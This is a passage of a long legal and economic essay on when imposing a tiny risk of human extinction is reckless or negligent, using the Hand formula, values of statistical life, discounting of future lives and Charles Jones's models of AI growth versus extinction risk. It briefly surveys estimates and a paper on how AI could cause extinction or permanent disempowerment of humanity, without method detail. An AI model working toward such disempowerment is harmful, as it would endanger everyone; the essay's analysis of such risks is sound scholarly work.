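| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 million |

The far smaller calculated risk in the second row hardly changes the result, while a tenfold change in the chance of a flaw changes it about tenfold. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to courts. It mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. Nobody can be that sure they made no mistake, so a court would learn more by asking how carefully others had checked the argument.

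The correction can change whether a risk counts as reckless on the sliding scale. Of the three rules that start at 1 percent for one death, only strict proportion would make a run with a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction reckless. Correcting the risk to 1 in 990,000 raises the expected deaths from 80 to about 8,080. The run would then be reckless under the other two rules as well, because the corrected risk is about nine times the limit under the slower rule and just above the floor of 1 in 1 million. The result also depends on the starting figure. If the slower rule began at one in six, as in the revolver example, its limit would be about 1 in 540,000, and the corrected risk would be below it.

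The corrected figure is an evidential probability. A director who sincerely accepted the scientists' number would believe the risk was 1 in 100 million, even if a more careful person would have put it a hundred times higher. That mistake could be negligent, but it would not make the director aware of the larger risk. That might change if the director knew the calculation was unreliable. Simons, drawing on Treiman, suggested that someone who knows they have little idea how large a risk is, and that it could well be substantial, may already be conscious of a substantial risk.

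### Whether the error rates are invented

There is some evidence for the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, though one could object that both 1 in 1,000 figures are guesses. Ord and colleagues cited a study of biomedical journals in which about 6 papers in 100,000 had been retracted. The study's researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions miss many errors, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, although physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

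One can estimate the chance that a report is flawed by considering separately whether its theory is adequate, whether its model applies the theory properly and whether its arithmetic is right. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The model was at fault in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because the designers had left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Arithmetic errors occur even when lives depend on the result, and studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. A longer argument is more likely to contain a mistake. One collider safety paper needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance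 of error at each would give about a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

There is much less evidence about how high the risk would be if the argument were flawed. Ord and colleagues conceded that we have very little idea what value to give it, yet the result depends heavily on it. In their example, changing this value from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 would give an overall risk of about 1 in 10,000, while changing it to 1 in 1 million would give about 1 in 500 million, only twice the calculated figure. An experiment can be safe even if the argument for its safety contains a mistake, just as a theorem can be true even if a proof of it is wrong.

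The best answer to this objection is that ignoring the second term also requires a guess. Anyone who accepts the calculated 1 in 1 billion assumes that the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk if there is one is well below 1 in 1 billion. That is a very confident assumption, and whoever wants to run the experiment should have to defend it. The best defense is a second argument that does not depend on the first, since both would then have to fail. Ord and colleagues also considered that they might be wrong. Even with a 90 percent chance that reports deserve to be taken at face value, the overall risk in their example would be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

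Some critics feared that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it is harder to apply to experiments for which someone has proposed a barely plausible mechanism.

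A number that nobody can support is poor evidence in a criminal trial, because the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A director who had relied on a competent report could easily raise such a doubt. The flawed-argument formula therefore gives little basis for convicting someone who trusted the first report, though it is a strong reason to demand an independent check before an experiment.

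### How much a small mistake matters

Yaffe concluded from a similar difficulty that the law is right to require a substantial risk. In his example, an act is sure to bring the person who does it a benefit worth 1 and has a 1 percent chance of causing others harm worth 101. The expected harm is 1.01, which exceeds the benefit by 0.01, so the act is only slightly unjustified. If the true probability is 2 percent, the expected harm is 2.02 and exceeds the benefit by 1.02, about a hundred times as much. At a probability of 50 percent, the same mistake of one percentage point would hardly matter. Since nobody can tell to within a few percentage points how likely another person thought a harm was, Yaffe thought courts should not convict people of recklessness for insubstantial risks.

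He applied this even to someone who picks a bullet from a bag of 999 blanks and one live round and fires it at a person's head. He considered this a stupid and destructive prank but not a crime of recklessness, because the shooter might have been unsure how many bullets were in the bag or whether the gun would work.

This goes too far. The first example is sensitive to small mistakes because Yaffe chose numbers that almost exactly balance. The shooter gains next to nothing and risks a life, so halving or doubling the probability would not come close to justifying the shot. Uncertainty about a small probability is a good reason not to convict when the harm and the benefit are close in weight, but it does not justify a general minimum probability. Such uncertainty would help the twenty directors only if $10 billion and the expected deaths were nearly equal in weight.

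### Estimates of extinction risk from AI

Experts agree on a calculation in the laboratory example, but for artificial intelligence there is no accepted calculation and little agreement about the risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

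In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' estimates, but no higher. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical model's estimate rising from 7 percent at the lowest prices to 13.2 percent at the highest. Having the models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates but raised the upper end of the ranges they gave.

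The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10 percent is right, because the models learned from much of the same writing, including published surveys of experts. 18 percent of their explanations referred to such sources. Kauk did not regard the answers as independent judgments, and a court that treated them as the opinions of 241 experts would mostly be counting the same human opinions again.

Other researchers, including Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), examine ways AI might cause extinction or permanent disempowerment without estimating how likely any of them is. Their paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, breaks each one into steps, such as a harmful event, its spread and a failure to recover, and argues that evidence for one step does not establish the others. Their caution is reasonable, but the lack of an estimate does not mean the risk is small, and someone deciding whether to build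 a system still has to act on some view of the danger.

These percentages do not show how much risk any one developer adds, because the survey question covers all future advances in AI by anyone, with no time limit. It also includes disempowerment as well as death. If the percentages described a single company's decision, the sliding scale would hardly be needed, because the researchers' median already meets the fixed 5 percent minimum that Simons used as an illustration.

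The disagreement also shows why it matters whether a court uses belief or evidence. If two people built identical systems, one believing the risk was zero and the other that it was 70 percent, only the second would be aware of any risk, but an evidential test would treat them alike. A reasonable person who knew how widely the experts disagreed could not be confident that the risk was zero. If that person could not tell which experts were right and gave every answer equal weight, their estimate would be the mean, 16.2 percent, which is more than three times the median.

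### What a published estimate proves

Prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of what a defendant believed. The Colorado Supreme Court said in *Hall* that without an admission, jurors must infer awareness from circumstances such as training and experience. It cited a Connecticut case in which a man had installed a heater badly, and his safety training suggested that he had understood the danger of fire. Jurors may also consider what a reasonable person would have understood, but they must not confuse that with what the defendant knew.

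A developer who publishes an estimate of extinction risk would find it hard to claim later that they had never thought of the danger or had not realized how many people might die. An estimate for AI in general is weaker evidence of what they believed about their own system, because a person can believe that the technology is dangerous and that their own work makes it safer. A company's report is also better evidence against the people who wrote or approved it than against an employee who never read it.

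People do not always act on the probabilities they report. Yaffe gave the example of someone who says that two dark holes are equally likely to contain a biting spider but is twice as reluctant to reach into one of them. In his account, culpability depends on the belief that guides the person's behavior. A developer could say that a published estimate of 10 percent was a rough guess, or was meant to make the public take the subject seriously. A prosecutor could test this explanation against the developer's private messages, insurance and emergency plans.

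Awareness of a risk is also only one part of recklessness. A good enough reason can justify taking a known risk, as in surgery, and precautions can help the defense too. Simons described a 1999 New York case where an employer had consulted city officials about a dangerous pressurized water pipe and warned workers to avoid it. The state's highest court found no reckless endangerment because the defendants had tried to avert the risk instead of disregarding it. A developer who published a risk estimate along with serious safety measures could make the same argument.

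A test based on belief gives people a reason not to investigate. A laboratory can say it did not know of a risk if it never commissions a careful study, which would create evidence of its awareness. The Model Penal Code's rule against willful blindness covers only people who are aware of a "high probability" that some fact exists, so it would not cover a director who suspected a tiny risk. Simons considered extending recklessness to people who are unaware of a risk for a seriously culpable reason. That might cover a director who refused to commission a safety study, but he warned that such a vague standard could lead to inconsistent and arbitrary verdicts.

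## Calculating the break-even probability when everyone could die

A director who knows about the risk still has to decide whether the run is worth it. The director can calculate an answer with the Hand formula, a test from negligence law that originated in a dispute over a sunken barge.

### The sinking of the *Anna C*

On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. The tug *Carroll* came to fetch a barge from the next pier, and two men from the tug readjusted the *Anna C*'s lines. Soon afterward, all six barges broke loose and drifted downriver until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near its bottom. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The barge's attendant, who should have been on board, had gone ashore 21 hours before the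 barges broke loose.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit considered a barge that had broken away, been in a collision and sunk. The men who had handled the lines were at fault for the collision. The harder question was whether the barge's owner, the Conners Marine Company, should bear part of the loss from the sinking because it had left the barge unattended. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is liable if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) times the gravity of the resulting injury (L). The court held that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight unless he had an excuse for being away. The bargee had made up his excuse, so Conners had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

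Hand did not put numbers into his formula, so suppose that a bargee costs $20 a day and that leaving the barge unattended adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of losing it and its cargo. If the barge and cargo are worth $50,000, the expected loss is $50 a day and the owner should pay for the bargee. If they are worth $10,000, the expected loss is $10 a day and the owner may leave the barge unattended.

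### From the formula to a break-even probability

The break-even probability is the one at which the burden exactly equals the expected loss. Setting B equal to P × L and dividing both sides by L gives:

break-even probability = B / L

The break-even probability for the $50,000 barge is $20 divided by $50,000, or 1 in 2,500. For a barge worth ten times as much, it is 1 in 25,000. The break-even probability is therefore inversely proportional to the loss, and it has no minimum. The formula also gives a reason for starting at one probability rather than another, which the sliding scale did not.

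The only sure way for a laboratory to avoid the risk is to cancel the run. In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, Wright (2003) included in the burden any benefits a person gives up by not acting, so B is the $10 billion the run is worth. If each of the 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, L, the loss if everyone dies, is $80 quadrillion. The break-even probability is $10 billion divided by $80 quadrillion, or 1 in 8 million.

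The actual risk, 1 in 100 million, is 12.5 times smaller than the break-even probability, so the run passes. Its expected loss is $800 million, or 80 expected deaths valued at $10 million each. If the director allows for the chance that the safety calculation is flawed, the risk rises to about 1 in 990,000, the expected loss rises to about $81 billion, and the run fails.

A laboratory that passes the test can still be negligent if it omits a cheap precaution. Suppose that a $50 million shield would halve the risk of the run, reducing the expected loss by $400 million. Leaving it out would be negligent even though the run as a whole is worth the risk. Parson (2007) noted in *The Big One* that Hand's opinion is ambiguous about whether to compare total costs and risks or the effect of each additional precaution. The second comparison is usually the useful one, because spending heavily on a risk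 that nobody can reduce is a waste, however large the risk, while a small sum may eliminate another.

### Where the $10 million comes from

Economists call the $10 million figure the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from what people pay for small reductions in danger, such as bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or from the extra wages employers pay for risky work, so it is not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 to take a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

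These figures are American, but most of the people at risk live elsewhere. Hemel pointed out in *The End of the World As We Know It?* that the same method gives much lower values in poor countries, where workers may have to accept danger for little pay. Many people find that result repugnant. Using $2 million for everyone would raise the break-even probability to 1 in 1.6 million, which would make the run look even safer.

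A more serious problem is that the method assumes everyone else survives. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a small chance of death expects their children to outlive them. The same worker might demand far more to accept an equal chance of dying along with their children and everyone else who might remember them. Multiplying one worker's price by 8 billion leaves out that difference.

### Posner's $600 trillion

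Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who had done much to make the Hand formula famous, applied this kind of reasoning to human extinction in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He put the cost at $600 trillion. Parson explained that Posner started with 6 billion deaths, doubled the number to account for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000.

Posner's $50,000 per life was a hundredth of a more usual figure. He thought that people value their lives less, per unit of risk, when the risk is below 1 in a million. The philosopher Peter Singer called this "bizarre", but Hemel found it intuitive, because at some point nobody will pay more for a slightly better seat belt. But that behavior does not show that people value their lives less at low risks. Even at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 in 100 million chance of death is worth only ten cents, which few people would bother to spend. Parson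 added that people often overestimate tiny risks if they find them dreadful or beyond their control, as extinction surely is.

The discount also has the strange effect of pricing some smaller disasters above extinction. Posner considered a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people. Because its probability was above 1 in a million, he valued each life at $2 million and priced the disaster at $3 quadrillion, five times as much as extinction. Reason reported that in a talk about the book, Posner priced a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, also more than extinction.

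Posner's method would count 16 billion lives when applied to the laboratories. A run with a 1 in 1.1 million risk would have an expected loss of about $730 million. At a risk of 1 in 900,000, the method would value each life a hundred times more highly, and the expected loss would be about $89 billion. A run worth $10 billion would therefore pass at the first risk and fail badly at the second, although the two risks are nearly the same.

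Posner mostly used the formula in reverse, dividing what society spends on avoiding a disaster by the loss it would cause. This gives the probability at which the spending would make sense. At the time, governments spent about $4 million a year on the threat from asteroids. Dividing that by $600 trillion gives an implied annual extinction risk of 1 in 150 million, fairly close to scientists' estimates for the largest asteroids. For the smaller asteroid, the implied probability was about 1 in 750 million, while the estimated probability was 1 in 250,000. He concluded that governments should spend more, and Parson agreed. In such comparisons, the spending and the expected loss must cover the same period. Posner (2006) wrote in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that, for tsunamis, the annual cost of protection has to be compared with annual expected losses.

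Posner's calculation for a particle collider on Long Island was much less reliable. He estimated that the collider's benefits would exceed its costs by $400 million if it were perfectly safe, then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year that it would destroy the Earth. Over ten years, after discounting, that risk cost about $500 million, so the collider was not worth building. Parson showed that the answer changes easily with the assumptions. Another team's upper limit of 1 in 500 million would reduce the cost of the risk to $10 million, but using ordinary values for human life would multiply the cost by 40 to 100. Physicists whom Hemel interviewed rejected the whole exercise because they thought the risk was effectively zero.

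A critic at the libertarian Mises Institute objected to pricing lives at all and called the $600 trillion figure an unintentional *reductio ad absurdum*. The figure is hard to defend, but deciding whether to allow a run still means weighing deaths against benefits, even if no one names a price. Anyone who allows a run with $10 billion in benefits and 80 expected deaths values each life at no more than $125 million.

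### Counting people who do not exist yet

Posner's doubling allowed very little for future generations. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reported an estimate that humanity could last another 50 million years, long enough for 3 quadrillion more people to be born. Even at $50,000 each, losing them would cost $150 quintillion. On that basis, it would make sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the value of the global economy, on preventing a cataclysmic asteroid strike. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh mentions a far higher estimate of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived.

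Suppose the number of lives at stake is ten million times the number of people now alive, a multiple between those two estimates. At $10 million per life, L rises to $800 sextillion (an 8 followed by 23 zeros) and the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 80 trillion. The run now has an expected loss of $8 quadrillion against a benefit of $10 billion, so it fails the break-even test and would still fail if the benefit were a thousand times larger.

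The run no longer breaks even once more than 100 billion lives are at stake, which takes about 92 billion future people in addition to those alive today. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, roughly 100 billion people have already lived. A director who expects only as many people in the future as in the past would therefore have to cancel the run.

If L were infinite, the break-even probability would be zero. No benefit to people now alive could justify any chance of extinction, so the size of B would not matter. The same reasoning could permit almost anything. If the run had a 1 in 50 million chance of *preventing* extinction, that chance would outweigh the danger, and the laboratory could ignore every ordinary drawback of going ahead. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide everything. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*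 (Phillips-Robins, 2022) urges government agencies to put numbers on extinction risks, but warns them not to rely on the numbers alone when a tiny probability of a huge loss determines the answer.

One way to keep L finite is to discount future lives, as economists discount future money. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued forever and each year's births counted for 3 percent less than the previous year's, all future births would count for about 4.3 billion present lives. The break-even probability would then be about 1 in 12 million, and the run would pass. It would fail only if the discount rate were below about 0.14 percent.

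Discounting lives has consequences that few people would accept, though. As Leigh pointed out, at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. A small discount for the chance that humanity dies out anyway is easier to defend, but it may be too small to justify the run.

Another reply is that value has an upper bound, so beyond some point additional future lives add almost nothing. The break-even probability then cannot fall below B divided by the maximum loss. If extinction could be at most ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, the minimum would be 1 in 80 million and the run would just pass, but if it could be a hundred times as bad, the minimum would be 1 in 800 million and the run would fail. A bound prevents infinite losses, but someone still has to decide where to set it, and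 that choice can determine whether the run passes.

| Lives counted, at $10 million each | Loss (L) | Break-even probability | Run with a 1 in 100 million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive now | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 8 million | passes |
| Those alive now and future births, discounted at 3 percent | $123 quadrillion | about 1 in 12 million | passes |
| 3 quadrillion | $30 sextillion | 1 in 3 trillion | fails |
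| 80 quadrillion | $800 sextillion | 1 in 80 trillion | fails |

Shulman and Thornley recommended that governments base policy on the interests of people alive now. Many citizens do not think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that did think so would have to impose extreme burdens on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, perhaps by raising taxes to build underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it.

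Shulman and Thornley also thought much more spending could be justified without counting future lives. They estimated that spending $400 billion on precautions against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over a decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. Even with a low value for each life and a high discount rate, the benefit would be $646 billion, about $517 billion of it for Americans already alive.

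This is a good argument about what a democracy can ask its citizens to pay, but it is less persuasive about the risks a laboratory may impose on them. Canceling the run would cost the equivalent of $1.25 per person, which is not an extreme sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley also accepted that governments should fund protection for future generations as far as present people are willing to pay for it. If people now alive valued humanity's survival at 12.5 times their own lives, the run would fail the cost-benefit test even without counting future people directly.

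A court would probably count only the living. Some philosophers deny that extinction harms people who never come into existence, and those people cannot sue. But a director could not cite their inability to sue as evidence that their lives have no value.

### How often courts use the formula

Wright argued that the Hand formula is largely an academic invention. In about five decades as a federal judge, Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and by Wright's account he never used it to decide a case. In *Carroll Towing* he estimated neither the risk nor the burden. The owner lost because the bargee had no excuse for his absence, and any honest excuse would apparently have been enough, however great the danger. Two years later, in a very similar case involving an unattended railroad float, the same court found no negligence and did not mention the formula.

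Hand himself came to doubt that the arithmetic could be done. In a 1949 case about a truck that skidded on ice, he wrote that "all such attempts are illusory", since nobody has the necessary statistics. Few other judges took up the formula. By July 2002, federal appeals courts had cited *Carroll Towing* 57 times, and 25 of those citations came from Posner's court after he joined it. Judges rarely include the test in jury instructions.

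Wright's evidence is strong against the claim that the formula explains how courts decide cases, but weaker against using the formula to check a decision in advance. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of tort law, an influential summary of the subject, has described negligence as a balance of risk and usefulness since 1934, although Wright thought this description had little basis in earlier cases. He believed that courts instead ask who is endangering whom, and for whose benefit. If he is right, a laboratory that passed the formula's test could still lose in court.

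Hand's other opinions also suggest that he would not have trusted a calculation when many lives were at stake. In a 1931 case about the danger of a crowded ship sinking, he wrote that "nothing but the extremest precautions could exculpate anyone concerned in the venture". In 1938 he added that some harms may be so great that whoever causes them should be liable even without negligence.

### Comparing people one pair at a time

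The usual version of the formula adds up everyone's burdens and everyone's expected losses. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a law review article, rejects this as the first step. Its example is a company that could spend $1,001 to remove a 10 percent chance of $10,000 in damage to one resident's property. The resident's expected loss is $1,000, so the usual formula doesn't require the company to spend the money. But the company's 100 shareholders would each pay only about $10, and it seems unfair to make one person bear a $1,000 risk to spare each shareholder that amount.

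The article proposes comparing individuals in pairs, starting with the person who would bear the largest burden and the person who faces the largest expected loss. If one clearly has more at stake, that person's interest prevails. If their stakes are roughly equal, the next pair is compared, and totals matter only if every pair is roughly equal. This would explain why a jury punished Ford over the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a collision. Ford had argued that a safer design would cost the industry $137 million and prevent only $49.5 million in harm. But the design cost $11 a car, and the article estimates that some drivers' expected losses were far greater.

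This approach exposes people to the risk of extinction, even though death is much worse than a lost investment. A 1 in 100 million chance of death, at $10 million per life, is an expected loss of ten cents for each person. If the $10 billion would go to 1,000 investors, canceling the run would cost each of them $10 million. In the first comparison, $10 million far exceeds ten cents, so the run goes ahead.

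It would go ahead even at the corrected risk of 1 in 990,000, when each person's expected loss is about $10. The usual formula would forbid that run, because the total expected loss is eight times the benefit. Adding quadrillions of future people would not stop it from going ahead, since none of them would have more at stake than someone alive today. Everyone on Earth is in the same position as the customers in another of the article's examples, who each face a 1 percent chance of a paper cut that the seller could prevent only by giving up $10,000.

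The outcome depends on who would receive the $10 billion. If it were spread evenly over the world's population, canceling would cost each person $1.25, while the corrected risk would cost each person about $10. Canceling would then be better whether we compared the amounts per person or the totals. It is hard to believe that a risk to everyone becomes more acceptable when fewer people profit from it.

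A possible remedy, which the article allows, is to tolerate larger differences between individuals when the difference in the totals is very large. With enough tolerance, we would judge extinction cases by the totals after all. Comparing individuals in pairs is a good way to stop a company from sacrificing a few people for the small gains of many, but it is a poor way to judge a disaster in which everyone loses equally.

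### From negligence to recklessness

Someone who fails the Hand test by a single dollar is negligent. Recklessness also requires awareness and a gross deviation, so a narrow failure should not be enough. In *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), Hand considered how large the failure must be. A driver had cut a blind corner at 15 miles an hour and injured a passenger, who had to prove gross negligence under Vermont law. Gross negligence resembles recklessness but does not always require awareness. Hand wrote that the driver's burden must fall so far short of the risk that "some opprobrium or reproach attaches to him". He thought the driver's fault was too ordinary for that. The Supreme Court reversed him, relying on Vermont's verbal description of gross negligence rather than a comparison of quantities.

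No court has said how far the expected loss must exceed the burden for a risk to be reckless. If it had to be at least ten times the burden, the threshold for a single run would be ten times the break-even probability, or 1 in 800,000 when only present lives count. Doubling the loss would still halve the threshold. Under this rule, a director who knew the risk was 1 in 990,000 would be negligent but not reckless, because the expected loss would be only about eight times the burden.

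When future lives count, the expected loss of the original run is 800,000 times its benefit, which would be a gross deviation by almost any standard. But the loss exceeds the benefit only under a moral view that many law-abiding people reject. A director could point out that government analysts do not count 80 quadrillion unborn people when they decide whether a road is safe enough. A jury that counted only the living would find that the benefit was 12.5 times the expected loss, so it would find no deviation.

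## Weighing the benefits and the lack of consent

The break-even calculation uses only the size of the benefit. A jury deciding whether a risk was unjustifiable can also ask what the benefit is, who receives it and whether the people in danger agreed to the risk.

### The surgeon

In *Hall*, the Colorado Supreme Court held that whether a risk is justifiable depends on weighing the nature and purpose of the conduct against the risk. Its example was a surgeon whose operation has a 75 percent chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. The surgeon is not reckless, even though the risk is four and a half times that from the revolver with one bullet.

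The operation lowers the patient's chance of death from 100 percent to 75 percent. If the patient had a 60 percent chance of surviving without surgery, the same operation would raise the chance of death from 40 percent to 75 percent, and the surgeon would need some other very strong reason to perform it. When the only purpose is survival, the risk of death from operating may not exceed the risk of death without surgery. The limit for removing a harmless mole is far lower, because the patient gains only a better appearance.

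The surgeon's case is also easy because the patient who might die is the one who might be saved, and has normally agreed to the operation. A laboratory run endangers eight billion people without their consent, and many of them may gain nothing from it.

### Which benefits count

Lives saved are the easiest benefit to compare with lives at risk, because nobody has to put a price on a life. If the run would lead to a drug that saved 1,000 people, that would outweigh the 80 expected deaths. But if 80 quadrillion present and future lives are at stake, the expected loss is 800 million lives, and the drug's benefit is negligible by comparison.

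A reduction in other extinction risks would still matter. Suppose the run would teach us how to deflect asteroids and so lower the chance of extinction by 3 in 100 million. Humanity would be safer on balance however many future people we count, because the same number of lives would be lost whether an asteroid or an experiment caused the extinction.

The director would need good evidence for this benefit, though. Allowing for the chance that the safety argument was flawed raised the run's risk to about 1 in 990,000, more than thirty times the claimed reduction. Doubts about the asteroid research would not increase its benefit in the same way, because a mistaken plan would probably fail to deflect an asteroid.

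Profit is a weaker justification because juries are supposed to consider society's interests, not just the defendant's. A laboratory's profit may reflect what its customers gain, but it may also be money that a competitor would have earned by selling them much the same product. If competitors would otherwise have earned $9.5 billion of the $10 billion, society would gain only $500 million, less than the run's expected loss of $800 million.

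The value of knowledge is harder to measure. Hemel considered it when he wrote about Posner's calculation for the collider on Long Island. He treated Posner's 1 in 10 million as the risk over ten years, which gave 600 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people. The physicist John Huth told him the collider might provide insights into the early universe and perhaps black holes, and Hemel asked whether those insights were worth dying for. The physicists he interviewed dismissed the risk, so they did not have to say how many deaths such knowledge would justify. Congress was paying $2 billion for the collider, but we cannot infer from that whether it would have accepted a further cost of $6 billion, the value of 600 lives at $10 million each.

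### How much risk faster growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considered a much larger benefit. He supposed that AI could make the economy grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it carried a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He valued a year of life at about six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing any future year is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of that year's consumption. The growth adds 10 percent, so using AI is worthwhile. If the risk were 2 percent, the loss would be 12 percent and society should not start.

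As people grow richer, they value their lives more relative to consumption. In the example with a 1 percent annual risk, they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, society should continue for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. Jones described his annual risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up".

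A second model does not need such figures because it calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking. AI is worth using in this model if expected well-being, allowing for the chance that everyone dies, is higher with AI than without it. Jones assumed that without AI, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year and people would live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption would either grow by 10 percent a year or become unlimited at once, and life expectancy would either stay the same or double. The table gives the largest acceptable risk in each case.

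| Value of each further doubling of consumption | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The figures in the middle row are low because well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's assumptions, even unlimited consumption would raise an average American's well-being by only a sixth. Someone whose only alternative was today's living standards forever would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to reach that ceiling. But ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

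Longer lives make a large risk acceptable because extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones found that this effect grows when future years count for nearly as much as present ones. With unlimited consumption and the middle row's assumptions, this greater weight on future years lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if they double.

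A 91 percent chance of ending humanity seems far too high to accept so that the survivors could live to 200. The result depends on treating a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledged that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risks. He also pointed out that it may be better to wait until AI is safer. A developer could not justify a 4 percent risk by citing the 4.9 percent limit if a few years of safety research would reduce it to 1 percent.

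These limits are far higher than the laboratory's break-even probability because the assumed benefits are far larger. The run is worth $1.25 for each person alive, whereas the AI in Jones's model makes everyone several times richer within a couple of decades. Jones also assumed that everyone benefits equally, so we cannot use his model to judge whether a company may impose a risk on people who would gain little.

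Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that developers will build AI and asked how much society should spend to make it safer. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the average American produces in a year. In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or too hard to reduce. These figures exclude future generations. By comparison, Americans gave up about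 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

A developer might show that AI's benefits justify a 1 percent risk and still have no excuse for leaving out precautions that would cut that risk by a third.

### Taking a risk with other people's lives

When economists compare total costs and benefits, a large enough gain for some people can outweigh a danger to others. Many people would object that no amount of profit entitles a laboratory's investors to risk the lives of strangers without their consent.

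The objection must allow some risks without everyone's consent, or nobody could drive a car. Simons's account of careful driving suggests that such a risk may be acceptable if everyone exposed to it gains enough in return. The run would not meet this condition if the whole $10 billion went to investors. But at ten cents a person, the laboratory could compensate everyone on Earth for $800 million and keep $9.2 billion. At the corrected risk of 1 in 990,000, compensation would cost about $81 billion, far more than the run is worth. The laboratory would have to pay in advance, because an accident would kill everyone.

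Ten cents may be too little, because the $10 million figure comes largely from workers who chose dangerous jobs, and people who care more about safety tend to avoid those jobs. Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) noted that some estimates run to $20 million or more, and that people cannot make this choice when someone else imposes the risk. Income would also affect which risks people accept. As Jones observed, people in the poorest countries have more to gain from rapid growth and might accept a gamble that richer people would refuse.

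Some people would refuse any payment to accept a risk. Viscusi described a survey in which shoppers would pay an extra $1.04 per bottle for an insecticide that lowered the risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When researchers offered a discount on an insecticide that raised the risk by 5 in 10,000, almost everyone refused to buy it at any price. When the increase was only 1 in 10,000, 77 percent still refused. The others wanted $2.86 off, about 14 times as much per unit of risk as shoppers would pay for a reduction. If people demanded 14 times the usual amount to accept a risk of extinction, the break-even probability would fall from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 112 million, and the run would narrowly fail the cost-benefit test.

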